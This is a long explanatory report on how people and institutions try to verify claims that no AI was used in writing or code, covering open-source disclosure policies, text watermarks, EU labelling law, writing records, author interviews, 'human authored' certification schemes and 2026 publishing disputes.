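The Linux kernel's current rules, in its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants*, no longer require the label, but they still forbid AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line. The person submitting the code must review it, check that its licence is compatible and take full responsibility for it. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical post on a personal blog, quotes a report by the news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how people work, but in the covering letter that introduces a set of changes instead of the permanent record. Reviewers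 can use the information there, but people who search the kernel's history years later may not find it.

### What other projects ask for

Open-source projects differ on whether contributors must disclose AI use. *"We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]"* (2026) examined 281 AI policies from popular projects, of which 137 required disclosure, 131 gave no guidance on it and 13 said it was unnecessary. One project warns that it will reject a pull request on mere suspicion of undisclosed AI use. This rule avoids the kernel's problem because it requires no proof, but honest contributors will have pull requests rejected when their code looks suspicious.

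Some projects try to make disclosure more precise or more attractive. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes how PicoClaw makes every contributor choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". The last option covers both people who used no AI and those who took some suggestions from it, so even an accurate answer can't support a no-AI claim. Terraform, a tool for managing computer infrastructure, asks people who submit work through an LLM agent to mark the title "for expedited processing", which gives them a reason to disclose that they used one.

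In 2025, QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, adopted a policy of declining any contribution "believed to include or derive from AI generated content", mainly because of copyright. QEMU's contributors sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, the same statement that a "Signed-off-by" line confirms in the kernel, to certify that they wrote the code or that its licence allows them to pass it on. The message introducing the ban argued that nobody could credibly sign this for LLM output while the law on it remained unclear. A programmer may understand every line an LLM produced without knowing whether the model reproduced it from somebody else's work.

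The same message suggested revisiting the question in a few years, but QEMU developer Paolo Bonzini reopened it sooner. Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* describes his proposal to accept AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, provided contributors disclose it. Most of these tasks leave the author little creative freedom, so there is less risk of copying something protected by copyright.

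The *contribution policy 2026* of Godot, a free program for making video games, requires "all code to be human authored" but allows AI for menial tasks such as completing a line, if the contributor discloses it. Code that meets this rule may therefore contain some AI-generated text. The policy, which emphasises volunteers' time, also bans AI-generated messages to maintainers, except for machine translations of something a person wrote, because volunteer reviewers "do not want to talk to a machine".

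Code reviewers are under pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up the role because of the time wasted on poor AI contributions. Beale counted only the kernel fixes that maintainers had accepted, and found about 1,200 a month through 2025 and between 2,300 and 3,200 a month from April to September 2026, as AI tools came into wide use. In AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that reviewers' comments on AI-assisted pull requests had fallen to 36 per cent of the early-2024 rate. Comments on other pull requests had fallen to 46 per cent, so the strain isn't limited to AI code.

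### Judging the contributor's understanding

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks projects should ask whether contributors understand their code, whatever tools they used. In the October debate, he rejected "stupid rules" against particular tools and joked that developers who wanted such rules should also give up compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Similarly, under a draft policy for Bitcoin Core, the main software behind Bitcoin, contributors are welcome to use AI as a coding tool and are responsible for whatever they publish.

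This approach is more practical because a reviewer can test whether someone understands the code, but has no such test for which tools they used. The reviewer might ask why a function locks a file before reading it, or what would happen if two users saved at once. Someone who can't answer probably won't be able to repair the code later, even if they wrote every line by hand.

Projects with bans can reply that a compiler only translates what the programmer wrote, whereas an LLM may supply code whose origin the programmer doesn't know. Understanding that code does not settle who owns it. Questioning contributors also takes reviewers' time, which Godot is trying to save. And a contributor can paste the reviewer's questions into a chatbot, so Godot's rule against AI-written messages protects the test of understanding as well as the volunteers' patience. But that rule is no easier to enforce than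 a ban on AI code.

Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued that clear expectations about AI are useful even if some people ignore them. Honest contributors will follow a rule they know about, and a ban may persuade others to work elsewhere. But a project can't conclude that the rule is working just because no one admits to using AI.

LPAR makes a more ambitious legal argument for keeping labels. American copyright law protects only the human part of a partly AI-generated work, so it warns that a kernel without labels could become impossible to protect, and that companies could then ignore the licence that keeps it free. The official guidance in the post tells people who register a work to identify and claim the parts they wrote, but doesn't say that they lose copyright in those parts if their records are poor. Losing the labels could still make it harder to establish who wrote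 what, although labels on a tenth of commits were never a reliable record.

The kernel's rules now put more weight on things a reviewer can check. Someone who uses an AI assistant to look for bugs must have it try to build a reproducer, a small test that triggers the bug, and then try to confirm that the proposed fix works. If the assistant could not do either, the report must say so. A maintainer can run the test without knowing who wrote it.

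## Can watermarks or writing records show that no AI was used?

Anyone can delete the credit line that a coding agent adds to its work. A watermark is harder to remove because it is a hidden statistical pattern that an LLM's maker builds into the wording of the output, which software can later recognise. ICML's hidden phrases worked differently, by getting a chatbot to copy words planted in the paper under review. Finding a watermark can discredit a no-AI claim, but not finding one does little to support it. An author who wants to support the claim needs a writing record, which is evidence of how the work was made, such as dated drafts or a keystroke log.

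### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed a scheme that uses a secret key and the previous token to split the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list each time the LLM chooses a token. The split looks random to anyone without the key. After "very", the word "cold" might be green and "chilly" red, while after "rather" they might be reversed.

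The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token before turning the scores into probabilities. This multiplies the odds of a green token by *e*^δ. If δ is 2, the odds rise about 7.4-fold, so where green and red tokens were equally likely, the model now picks a green one 88 per cent of the time. But a red token that had a 99.9 per cent probability still has a 99.3 per cent probability. The model can therefore write "Mathematica" after "Newton's Principia" whatever that token's colour, though such predictable tokens add almost nothing to the watermark.

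Anyone with the key can recreate the splits and count the green tokens, without needing the model or the original request. Let γ be the share of the vocabulary on the green list. People who write unaided know nothing about the lists, so about that share of their tokens should be green. For a text of *T* tokens, *G* of them green, the test calculates

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what is expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green. About 100 would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The excess of 30 gives a *z* of about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at 4, which a human-written text should exceed only about once in 33,000 times.

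Editing weakens the pattern quickly. If someone replaces 50 of the 200 tokens, at scattered points, each replacement affects two tokens: the new one and the one after it, whose colour depended on the original. About half of these 100 tokens will be green by chance, and about 65 of the other 100 will still be green. The total drops to 115 and *z* to 2.1, well below the threshold. In a text four times as long, the same proportion of edits would leave *z* at 4.2, so a watermark can still be detectable in a chapter after a level of editing that would hide it in a short review.

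### The watermarks that companies use

Favouring green tokens makes the model use some words more often. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, largely avoids this. It draws several candidate tokens using the model's normal probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament in which the key helps decide each winner. A detector with the key checks whether the chosen tokens did better in these contests than chance would predict.

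OpenAI's method, textGrain, has a similar aim. Li Xiang, the textGrain paper's first author, gave a simplified example in an interview for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a *China Science Daily* article by Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026). A model is equally likely to finish "The weather today is very…" with "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent, and the other half lower it to 30 per cent. Averaged over all the keys, the two words remain equally likely, but a detector with the key that was used can check for the shift.

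Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own test results. With the false positive rate set at 1 per cent, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token psychology passages (around 150 words) and 95 per cent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. In a test of edited 400-token texts, replacing 10 per cent of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 per cent, according to Fan. Replacing a quarter cut it to 17 per cent.

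The French company Mistral published a rival watermarking method in December 2026. *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports that the method detects 91 to 95 per cent of watermarked 256-token passages, with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and that it beats both SynthID-Text and textGrain. OpenAI had found textGrain at least as good as the methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. Each company ran its own comparison, so the rankings need independent testing.

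### What a found or missing watermark shows

Suppose that 1,000 people claim to have used no AI, but 200 of them did use it. An editor checks all their texts for one company's watermark, using a detector with the error rates from OpenAI's editing test. It finds the watermark in 92 per cent of unedited watermarked texts and wrongly reports it in 1 per cent of texts without one. The chance that a person used AI then depends heavily on how the 200 produced their texts.

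| What the 200 AI users did | AI users flagged | Honest writers flagged | Chance of AI use if flagged | Chance of AI use if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All used that company's model and changed nothing | 184 | 8 | 96% | 2% |
| Half did that, and half used a model with no watermark | 93 | 8 | 92% | 12% |
| Half used that company's model and replaced a quarter of the words, and half used a model with no watermark | 18 | 8 | 69% | 19% |

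Finding a watermark is good evidence of AI use in the first two cases and still considerable evidence in the third. The absence of a watermark reassures the editor only in the first case. In the third, it lowers the probability of AI use only from 20 per cent to 19 per cent. Someone making a false claim can choose to put themselves in the third case, or can use an unmarked model for everything.

Checking for every company's watermark would help, but an editor would need a separate detector for each company, because each detector works only with its own maker's key. Five detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, would together flag nearly 5 per cent of human-written texts. A lower false positive rate, like Mistral's, would make running several detectors more practical.

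Even a genuine watermark doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's version of SynthID-Text can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. If Claude translates something a person wrote, the whole translation carries the watermark, because Claude chose every word. The watermark would be a fair reason to reject a strict claim that no AI was used, but it wouldn't show whether a person had all the ideas.

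Anthropic points out that a text proofread by Claude still consists almost entirely of the writer's own words, so the few corrections may carry too little of the watermark to detect. Light corrections therefore cause less trouble than Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) suggests when it warns that people who use Claude only to clean up or format a press release could leave an AI signature in it. For the same reason, a writer who broke a total ban by having Claude fix the grammar would probably go undetected. Code also carries a weaker watermark than most prose, since changing a token may break the program.

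### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched from that date, and older systems had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Another firm, Cobalt, says text in circulation before August needs no mark. The Act also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied.

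A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. In practice, it requires at least two layers of marking for most content, such as a watermark and signed metadata (information attached to a file). Freshfields, also a law firm, notes that one layer is enough for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that very short text is exempt.

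These duties fall on the company that provides the AI. A separate rule requires whoever publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest to label it, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. European readers therefore can't treat a missing label as an implicit claim that an article contains no AI-generated text.

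The law has changed what companies do. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) reported that Google watermarked text and OpenAI did not, and it found no text watermark at Anthropic. A year later, all three companies had announced text watermarks, though with different coverage.

| Company | Where text carries a watermark | Who can check for it |
|---|---|---|
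| Anthropic | Worldwide, on 19 listed Claude models | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers |
| Google | In Gemini | In late 2025, approved journalists, media professionals and researchers |
| OpenAI | By default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU; business customers elsewhere can switch it on for some models | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

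In August, Anthropic announced watermarking only for future models and promised to add older ones. By early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, some as old as Opus 3. On six of them, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October, describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Under OpenAI's plan, a chapter that an American novelist copies from ChatGPT would have no watermark. People who run a downloaded model on their own computer can also avoid watermarks, because they control the software that picks the tokens and can leave out the watermarking step.

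The restrictions on detectors also keep ordinary readers from checking a claim themselves. Rijo reports that OpenAI worried about both missed watermarks and false positives. Li told Fan that another reason for the restrictions is that people could reword a text and resubmit it to an open detector until the watermark disappeared. Even a restricted detector could help measure how much AI text is in circulation. A researcher quoted by KQ2, a local American news site, compared this to testing wastewater for Covid-19, which shows how widespread the virus is but not who has it.

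### Signed labels on files

A content credential is a signed note in a file's metadata that follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It can record which camera or program made the file and how editing software changed it. The signature lets other programs check who issued the note and whether anyone has altered it. Anthropic attaches credentials to supported image files that Claude makes, without naming the user.

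Credentials suit photographs better than prose. A camera can sign a picture as it takes it, which gives some evidence that the picture is not AI-generated. A word processor could sign a document in a similar way, but the signature would show only that the words were typed or pasted, not who thought of them. Credentials are also easy to lose. OpenAI lists uploads, format changes and screenshots among the ways that metadata disappears, and copying a paragraph into a new document leaves the credential behind.

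### What writing records capture

The simplest writing record is a set of dated drafts, which can show how the argument, scenes and sentences changed over several months. The dates on a writer's own computer are easy to alter, so a draft that an editor received by email at the time is better evidence. An author can also register a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text, with an outside service. Changing a single comma would produce a different hash, so a text that matches the registered hash is proven to have existed in exactly that form on the registered date.

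A writing record doesn't prove who or what wrote the text. The developer of ObraVera, a service that provides such records, acknowledges this, according to *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), in which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) recounts a *WIRED* report. The main exception is a draft reliably dated to before the first fluent chatbots appeared in late 2022. It is close to conclusive evidence that AI didn't write the passages it contains, but this will help fewer authors every year.

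Programs such as Google Docs automatically keep a version history, which saves the state of a document at many points. It can show whether an essay grew over three weeks or appeared all at once, but it may not show how each sentence developed between saves. A keystroke log shows this by recording every key press, deletion and paste with its time.

Several products turn records of how a document was written into a report for readers. Grammarly Authorship sorts the text by source, such as typing, pasting or AI generation, and can replay the writing. Phoenix lists Workings among several newer tools that claim to record an author's typing and revisions or to register digital fingerprints of the text.

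### Why typing out AI text defeats the log

Someone can open a chatbot on a phone and type its answer into the recorded document. The log will correctly show that a person typed the whole text. Max Spero, the head of Pangram, makes this point in Phoenix's account and adds that programs can do the typing automatically. His company sells a competing way to check authorship, but his objection is sound.

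Copying tends to look different from composing. Writers usually pause before a difficult sentence, abandon some openings and go back to change earlier paragraphs, while people copying text type steadily from start to finish. A typing log that shows 4,000 words entered in order with hardly any deletions should make an editor suspicious, though a writer who drafted the piece on paper would produce much the same log. A patient cheat can also add pauses and false starts, or ask the chatbot for a rough draft and two revisions to type in on different days.

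Faking a writing record by typing out a chatbot's answer takes much longer than falsely stating that no AI was used, especially for a novel. A detailed record is therefore better evidence than a statement alone, and it is stronger when the work is longer and more people saw drafts along the way. For a 500-word admissions essay, the typing takes perhaps 15 minutes, so the record adds little.

### Gaps in honest records

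Honest writers often produce incomplete or misleading records. They move between documents, dictate notes on a phone, or work on trains with no connection to the recording software. In the University of Kent blog post *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, Kerstin Cable, who works on the university's AI team, describes in unusual detail how she wrote one article. She wrote the first draft by hand, photographed the pages and asked ChatGPT to transcribe them without changing the wording. She corrected its misreadings, then asked it for copy-editing suggestions and criticism of her argument. After editing the text further herself in Word, she pasted in the occasional sentence that ChatGPT had improved.

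A writing record that began in Word would show most of the article being pasted from ChatGPT all at once, which would suggest far more AI writing than there was, because those words were hers. If she had retyped ChatGPT's suggested sentences instead of pasting them, the record would have missed the wording that did come from AI. A watermark would probably be faint in the transcribed part, since a model has few choices when it copies somebody's exact words. Her article would break a total ban on AI, but judging accurately which wording was hers would also require her notebook and her own explanation, because no single program collected all the evidence.

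### The burden of being recorded

A full keystroke log contains far more than a reader needs. It includes insults deleted from an email, confessions cut from a memoir and the hours when the writer works. A journalist's log might expose a confidential source named in an early draft. Writers who know that a stranger may replay their session could also become reluctant to try out a bad sentence, or could change their habits to look more human.

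Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, told *WIRED* that asking writers for extra proof of humanity is an unreasonable burden and that the guild does not support making such tools compulsory, Phoenix reports. Phoenix also reports that the publishing expert Jane Friedman doubts publishers and literary agents will widely adopt systems that take extra time or money. A publisher that requires a log will disadvantage authors who write by hand or dictate because of a disability. It would also be a mistake to hold a missing record against someone who had no reason to keep one when the work began. Accused novelists have offered records in later disputes, but by then it is too late to log the typing.

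Authors could keep their own writing records and share them only if a dispute arose. An editor could then inspect a few drafts of one disputed chapter instead of replaying every writing session. This preserves most of the evidence and intrudes much less on the author's privacy, but it still depends on the author having kept the drafts.

### Questioning the author

An editor or teacher can also ask the author specific questions about the work, such as why the second chapter changes narrator, which source supports a surprising figure, or what the author cut. Someone who pasted in an essay without reading it closely will struggle to answer.

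An MIT experiment gives some indirect evidence about whether asking people to quote their own writing can reveal chatbot use. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and then asked them to quote from their essays. In the ChatGPT group, 15 of 18 people could not do so correctly, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. If those rates held among 1,000 people who claimed not to have used AI, 200 of whom had used a chatbot, about 167 chatbot users and 89 honest writers would fail, so more than a third of those who failed would be honest. Groups of 18 are far too small to estimate these rates reliably, and the researchers were studying memory and brain activity, not testing a way to detect AI use.

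Real interviews could be more or less accurate. A good examiner asks about reasons as well as wording, which should help honest authors who have forgotten their exact sentences. But authors usually know questions are coming, and a dishonest one can study the text or rehearse the interview with a chatbot. People who are nervous or speaking a second language may explain their own work badly, and someone who wrote a paper two years ago may have forgotten why they chose a method.

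Questioning also tests understanding more directly than it tests AI use. A reviewer who found every flaw in a paper but had an LLM write the review would answer easily. Someone who hired a human ghostwriter might fail to answer questions about the book even if no AI was used. Even a sincere answer doesn't establish where an idea came from, because people can mistake a chatbot's idea for their own, as the memory experiment showed.

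Interviews work best alongside a writing record, because an editor can ask about specific changes between drafts, and those questions are hard to prepare for. For example, the editor might ask why the author cut a paragraph between the third and fourth versions. An author who did the work may have forgotten, but will usually remember enough of these decisions to give an account that fits the drafts. Someone who faked the drafts has to invent a reason for every change and keep the reasons consistent. Twenty-minute interviews for 1,000 submissions would take more than 300 hours, so few publishers could question everyone.

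## What do "human-made" certificates check?

Certificates let organisations vouch for human-made books without interviewing every author. The best documented is the Authors Guild's Human Authored mark, a logo for book covers. The Guild issues the mark based on the author's signed promise, without reading the book or running a detector on it.

### From registration to the cover

The Authors Guild first confirms who the author is. It checks members' identities when they join, and non-members prove theirs online through a company called Veriff. Members register books for free, and non-members pay $10 per title. The Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* explains that authors then sign a licence agreement for each book, promising that people wrote the text. All co-authors must sign before any of them can download the mark. The Guild gives each book a registration number and lists it in a public database,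 where readers can check that the author registered it.

Authors can certify only ten titles a year without special permission. This limit and the identity check hinder people who mass-produce AI books under invented names, but do little to stop an established novelist from certifying a book in which a chatbot wrote three chapters.

The Authors Guild opened the scheme to members in January 2025 and to everyone else in March 2026. By then, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. There seems to be no public report of the Guild revoking a certificate or suing over a false one. That could mean almost all of these authors are honest, or that false certificates go unnoticed.

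Literary Hub also wrongly told its readers that authors "submit their work for third party verification". The third party verifies the author's identity and never sees the work. *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, a post on Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about scams, had already called honour-system certificates "deceptive by their very nature", because the public would assume that somebody had checked. "Deceptive" is harsh, since the Guild openly says that authors certify themselves. But if a literary website can misunderstand the process, many book buyers probably will too.

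### How much AI the mark allows

A certified book may contain a *de minimis*, or trifling, amount of AI-generated text. Authors can accept corrections to single words from a grammar checker, but they can't have an AI tool rewrite full sentences. They can also use AI to make an index or suggest a title. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* set no percentage for AI text. In a 90,000-word novel, 1 per cent would be 900 words, or about three pages, and authors could reasonably disagree about whether that is trifling.

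The Authors Guild's advice about using AI for ideas has become stricter. When the Guild opened the scheme to the public, it said that using AI for research, brainstorming or outlining did not disqualify a book. It now accepts AI brainstorming and outlining "only at a very high level", and says that having AI develop characters or plot is outside the spirit of the mark. The formal definition still covers only the text, so the Guild probably couldn't treat an AI-devised plot as a breach. The logo on the cover doesn't show which version of the advice the author followed.

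An honest author can also break the rules without knowing it, for example if a freelance editor ran a few pages through a chatbot. Under the licence terms that Writer Beware quotes, authors must stop using the mark as soon as a book fails to meet the requirements, even if the Guild has not contacted them. They must also notify distributors and customers if the Guild asks.

### Objections to the honour system

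Jane Friedman, a Guild member who has a marketing partnership with it, wrote that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". She worries less about scammers than about legitimate authors who may not be entirely honest about their AI use. Other authors, she says, may not understand the risks or may think their use is acceptable. After talking to small presses that run manuscripts through Pangram, she suspects that 25 to 50 per cent of works, particularly nonfiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. She calls this a hunch, and it doesn't show how many of those writers had promised to avoid AI.

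Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that most authors are honest and that few would risk "liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars" for a certificate they don't need. She added that much of the economy relies on enforceable promises. The Guild points out that authors already promise publishers that a book is their own original work, which publishers don't verify before signing a contract.

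That comparison is partly fair, but a promise about AI is harder to enforce than a promise of originality, even when the contract is equally strict. Anyone who finds a copied book can expose the copying by comparing the two texts, while AI-generated text usually has no original to compare it with.

Rasenberger also said that no detector is accurate enough for the Guild's purposes. This is now hard to defend as far as false accusations are concerned. If Pangram did as well on whole books as on Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts, scanning 5,000 human-written titles would produce about one false alarm, which the Guild could investigate by asking for drafts. A clean scan would make the certificate better evidence, though still not proof. Rasenberger expects that the added expense of scanning would force the Guild to raise its fees.

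### Other certificates and badges

At least 12 competing labels existed by April 2026, according to *Really, you made this without AI?*, an article by Jess Weatherbed of The Verge that Daily AI News reposted. The labels differ in their definitions of "human" and in what they check.

| Scheme | What counts as human | Evidence and audit | Price | Response to a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | People wrote all but a trifling amount of the text | Identity check and signed licence; no audit of the text | $10 per title, free to members | Loss of the mark; possible legal action |
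| Society of Authors | No generative AI, except for help such as spelling, research and brainstorming | Signed declaration | Free to members | Unclear |
| ProudlyHuman | No more than minimal use of generative AI | Declaration and inspection of the text | Fee, amount unclear | Legal action against users who refuse to stop |
| Not by AI | People made at least 90% | Pledge from free users; no vetting | Free and paid versions | Unclear |
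| Made by Human | A person is behind the work, even if AI helped | None | Free | Unclear |
| Books by People | The author created the structure, voice and characters; AI only for spelling or formatting | Account of the writing, manuscript history and text analysis | Publisher membership, price unclear | Unclear |
| Authortegrity (on hold) | People created at least 50% | Identity, publishing history and detector; drafts if needed | Undecided before launch | Unclear |

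The Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, developed its scheme with the Authors Guild. Authors sign a declaration, which the law firm Wiggin summarises in *AI and Copyright*. Members pay nothing for the logo, according to AI Productivity's *UK Authors Launch 'Human Authored' Logo*. By September 2026, more than 1,400 authors had registered over 2,000 books (Dillon, 2026, *Human Authored*). The Writers' Union of Canada started a similar scheme in November. John Degen (2026), who worked on it, recalls in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* that one of the first questions he received was how the union would verify honest use. He thinks critics are too concerned with absolute proof, and he dislikes the "gotcha" trend of secretly running other people's writing through detectors.

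A novel that was 40 per cent AI-written could still have met Authortegrity's definition, but it would clearly fail the Guild's. The Not by AI rule even allows people to translate content with AI, according to an interview published by Website Planet, although a model then chooses the wording. Made by Human's main badge doesn't claim that a work is AI-free. The launch text in Hunted Space's *Made by Human* offers the badge for any creative work, "even when AI is part of the process".

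Books by People, which works with publishers, asks for more relevant evidence. According to its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI world*, a short review of each title covers how the author created the book, the manuscript's history and a "signature analysis". The definition quoted by Rare Book Monthly covers structure and character development, so it applies to some of the ideas as well as the wording. A manuscript history can help verify both, though an author can fake one. The UK's Intellectual Property Office has approved the scheme's regulations, but that doesn't mean it has checked the books.

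ProudlyHuman certifies entire companies as well as individual works. In April, ProudlyHuman (2026) announced that it had certified all the content of Manager Tools, a training business with three podcasts. Manager Tools keeps releasing new episodes, so an inspection of past work can't establish how it makes the later ones.

Authortegrity's founder, Damon Freeman, planned a series of increasingly burdensome checks that an ordinary author could pass but a mass producer of AI books would not bother with. Such checks could make a certificate more credible than an author's word alone. However, a novelist with a real identity and a long publishing history could pass many of them even after using AI. The app came out in October 2024 and was on hold by January 2026.

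Verify My Writing relies on a detector instead of the author's honesty. It gives a seal to texts that score at least 95 out of 100 for human writing, based on Pangram's analysis. Writer Beware reports that a scan costs up to $90 and the certificates another $10. An author whose text scores too low could reword it and pay for another scan.

Weatherbed found that most of the services she checked have a person examine sketches or drafts. She considers this the most reliable method available, though it takes a lot of work.

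### What a false certificate could cost

An author who lies to the Guild can lose the mark and may face claims for breach of contract, trademark infringement and consumer fraud. The Guild has some incentive to act because it must enforce its trademark to keep it. But Rasenberger says that any lawsuit would cost at least six figures and that the Guild has no litigation fund. Raising $100,000 would take all the fees from 10,000 registrations at $10 each, and the first 5,000 titles came from members, who pay no fee. The Guild is therefore more likely to send a warning letter or ask Amazon to remove the book than to sue.

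Before suing, the Guild would also need evidence that AI wrote more than a trivial amount of the text. If a false certificate could cost an author $200,000 but only one in 1,000 led to a payment, the average penalty would be $200.

A publisher can impose a more immediate penalty. Publishing contracts normally include a warranty, in which the author promises that the book is their own original work. If AI use breaks that promise, the publisher may be able to cancel the contract or demand its money back, depending on the terms. Austrian publishers have rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). A breach of an explicit clause like this is easier to identify than a breach of a general promise of originality.

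Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its planned German edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien, citing undisclosed use of generative AI. The case shows that such a loss is possible, but the cancellation was a commercial decision about disclosure. No court penalty for a false certificate seems to be publicly known.

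American authors may also make a false statement when they register their copyright, because the US Copyright Office requires applicants to exclude AI-generated text that is more than *de minimis*. Under the Copyright Act, a court can fine someone up to $2,500 for knowingly making a false statement about an important fact in an application. A knowing falsehood can also put the registration at risk, and a registration is generally needed before suing over copying of an American work. Using AI doesn't remove copyright from the parts a person wrote.

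Consumer-protection law may apply too, because a false mark on a cover can mislead buyers. Most buyers would lose only the price of a book, so few would sue on their own. A regulator or a group of buyers would have more reason to act, but they would have the same difficulty proving how the author wrote the book.

### Suspicion of books without a mark

One author asked Friedman whether readers who see certified books in a shop will assume that AI wrote the rest. Whether that assumption would be reasonable depends on how many honest authors and how many AI users apply for certificates. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 books contain enough AI text to disqualify them. The table shows what a reader could infer in three invented cases.

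| Eligible books certified | Ineligible books certified | AI share of certified books | AI share of uncertified books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| 5% | 1% | 8% | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 79% |

In the first case, AI users apply as readily as honest authors, so a certificate is no evidence that a book is human-made. In the second, most AI users are unwilling to make a false promise, so a certificate is useful evidence even without an audit. A missing certificate means almost nothing there, because few honest authors have one either. A missing certificate would be a good reason for suspicion only in the third case, where nearly every eligible book has one.

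Certification is still far from that common. The Guild certifies only books published in the United States, and the Society of Authors accepts only its members' books, published from 2020 onwards. A missing mark may therefore mean only that the author was not eligible or had never heard of the scheme. Readers could still treat unmarked books unfairly, particularly if they think certification is universal. Rasenberger agrees that labelling AI-generated books would be preferable, but says Congress has not required it and Amazon collects disclosures from authors without publishing them.

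### Whether readers will pay more

Friedman found no studies showing that certification increases a book's market value, and she says publishers don't seem eager to buy certification. She suspects that the mark mainly appeals to authors who oppose AI or feel insecure about their careers, and argues that having to advertise one's humanity may be "a sign of weakness". Her copy-editor, who reads a lot of fiction, disagrees and would value a human-authored signal if it involved more than passing a captcha.

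In the experiments on creative writing, readers rated the same work lower when they believed that AI was involved, which gives some reason to expect demand for certified work. But those ratings don't show how much more someone would pay for a certified novel. Weatherbed reports that the romance author Coral Hart earned a six-figure sum after producing more than 200 AI-generated novels in a year, but none was labelled as AI-generated, so their sales don't show that readers don't care. A bookseller could test demand by showing the mark to some online customers and not others, then comparing sales of the same books.

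## What has happened when an author's denial was challenged?

In at least five public disputes in 2026, a publisher, agent or prize organiser had to decide whether to believe a writer who said the work was their own. Nobody had conclusive proof, so most decisions were based on a detector's score and a loss of confidence in the author. Four of the five writers lost a contract, an agent or a place on a prize list before anyone had established how they wrote the work.

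| Work and author | When | Who raised the doubt | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shy Girl*, Mia Ballard | March | Readers, then the *New York Times* | Hachette dropped the book |
| A winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, by Nazir | May | Readers on social media | The organisers deferred to the judges, then opened a review |
| *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, Jerry Falade | July | An editor, by one account | His agents withdrew the book |
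| *C'était ça ou mourir*, Thélyson Orélien | September and October | An anonymous X account | He lost his place on the Goncourt longlist, then his Canadian publisher |
| *Wild Horse Country*, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens | November | A British publisher | Her agent dropped her and the book |

### When somebody else edited the book

Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* before Hachette released it in Britain in autumn 2025 and planned an American edition for April. Readers had complained for months about its prose and lack of depth, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers* (2026). Frank Landymore, of the technology site Futurism, describes a Reddit post, a YouTube video and a result of 78 per cent from the AI detector Pangram. A journalist who was also investigating the book had reports from Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai,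 but writes in Unpublished's *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year* that such reports should serve "only for guidance, not as proof of guilt".

Hachette took the horror novel *Shy Girl* off its website shortly after the *New York Times* approached it with evidence of AI use. It cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the British one, which had sold about 1,800 copies. According to Pajiba's *Publisher Hachette cancels horror novel Shy Girl over suspected AI use*, a spokeswoman told the newspaper that submissions must be the author's original work and that Hachette asks authors to disclose AI use.

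Ballard denied using AI herself and said someone who had edited the novel had used it. Briefly's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI* quotes her as saying "my name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do". If her account is right, the detectors could be correct about the text even though she didn't use AI herself. Hachette could reasonably refuse to publish the text either way, but how much blame she deserves depends on who added the AI wording.

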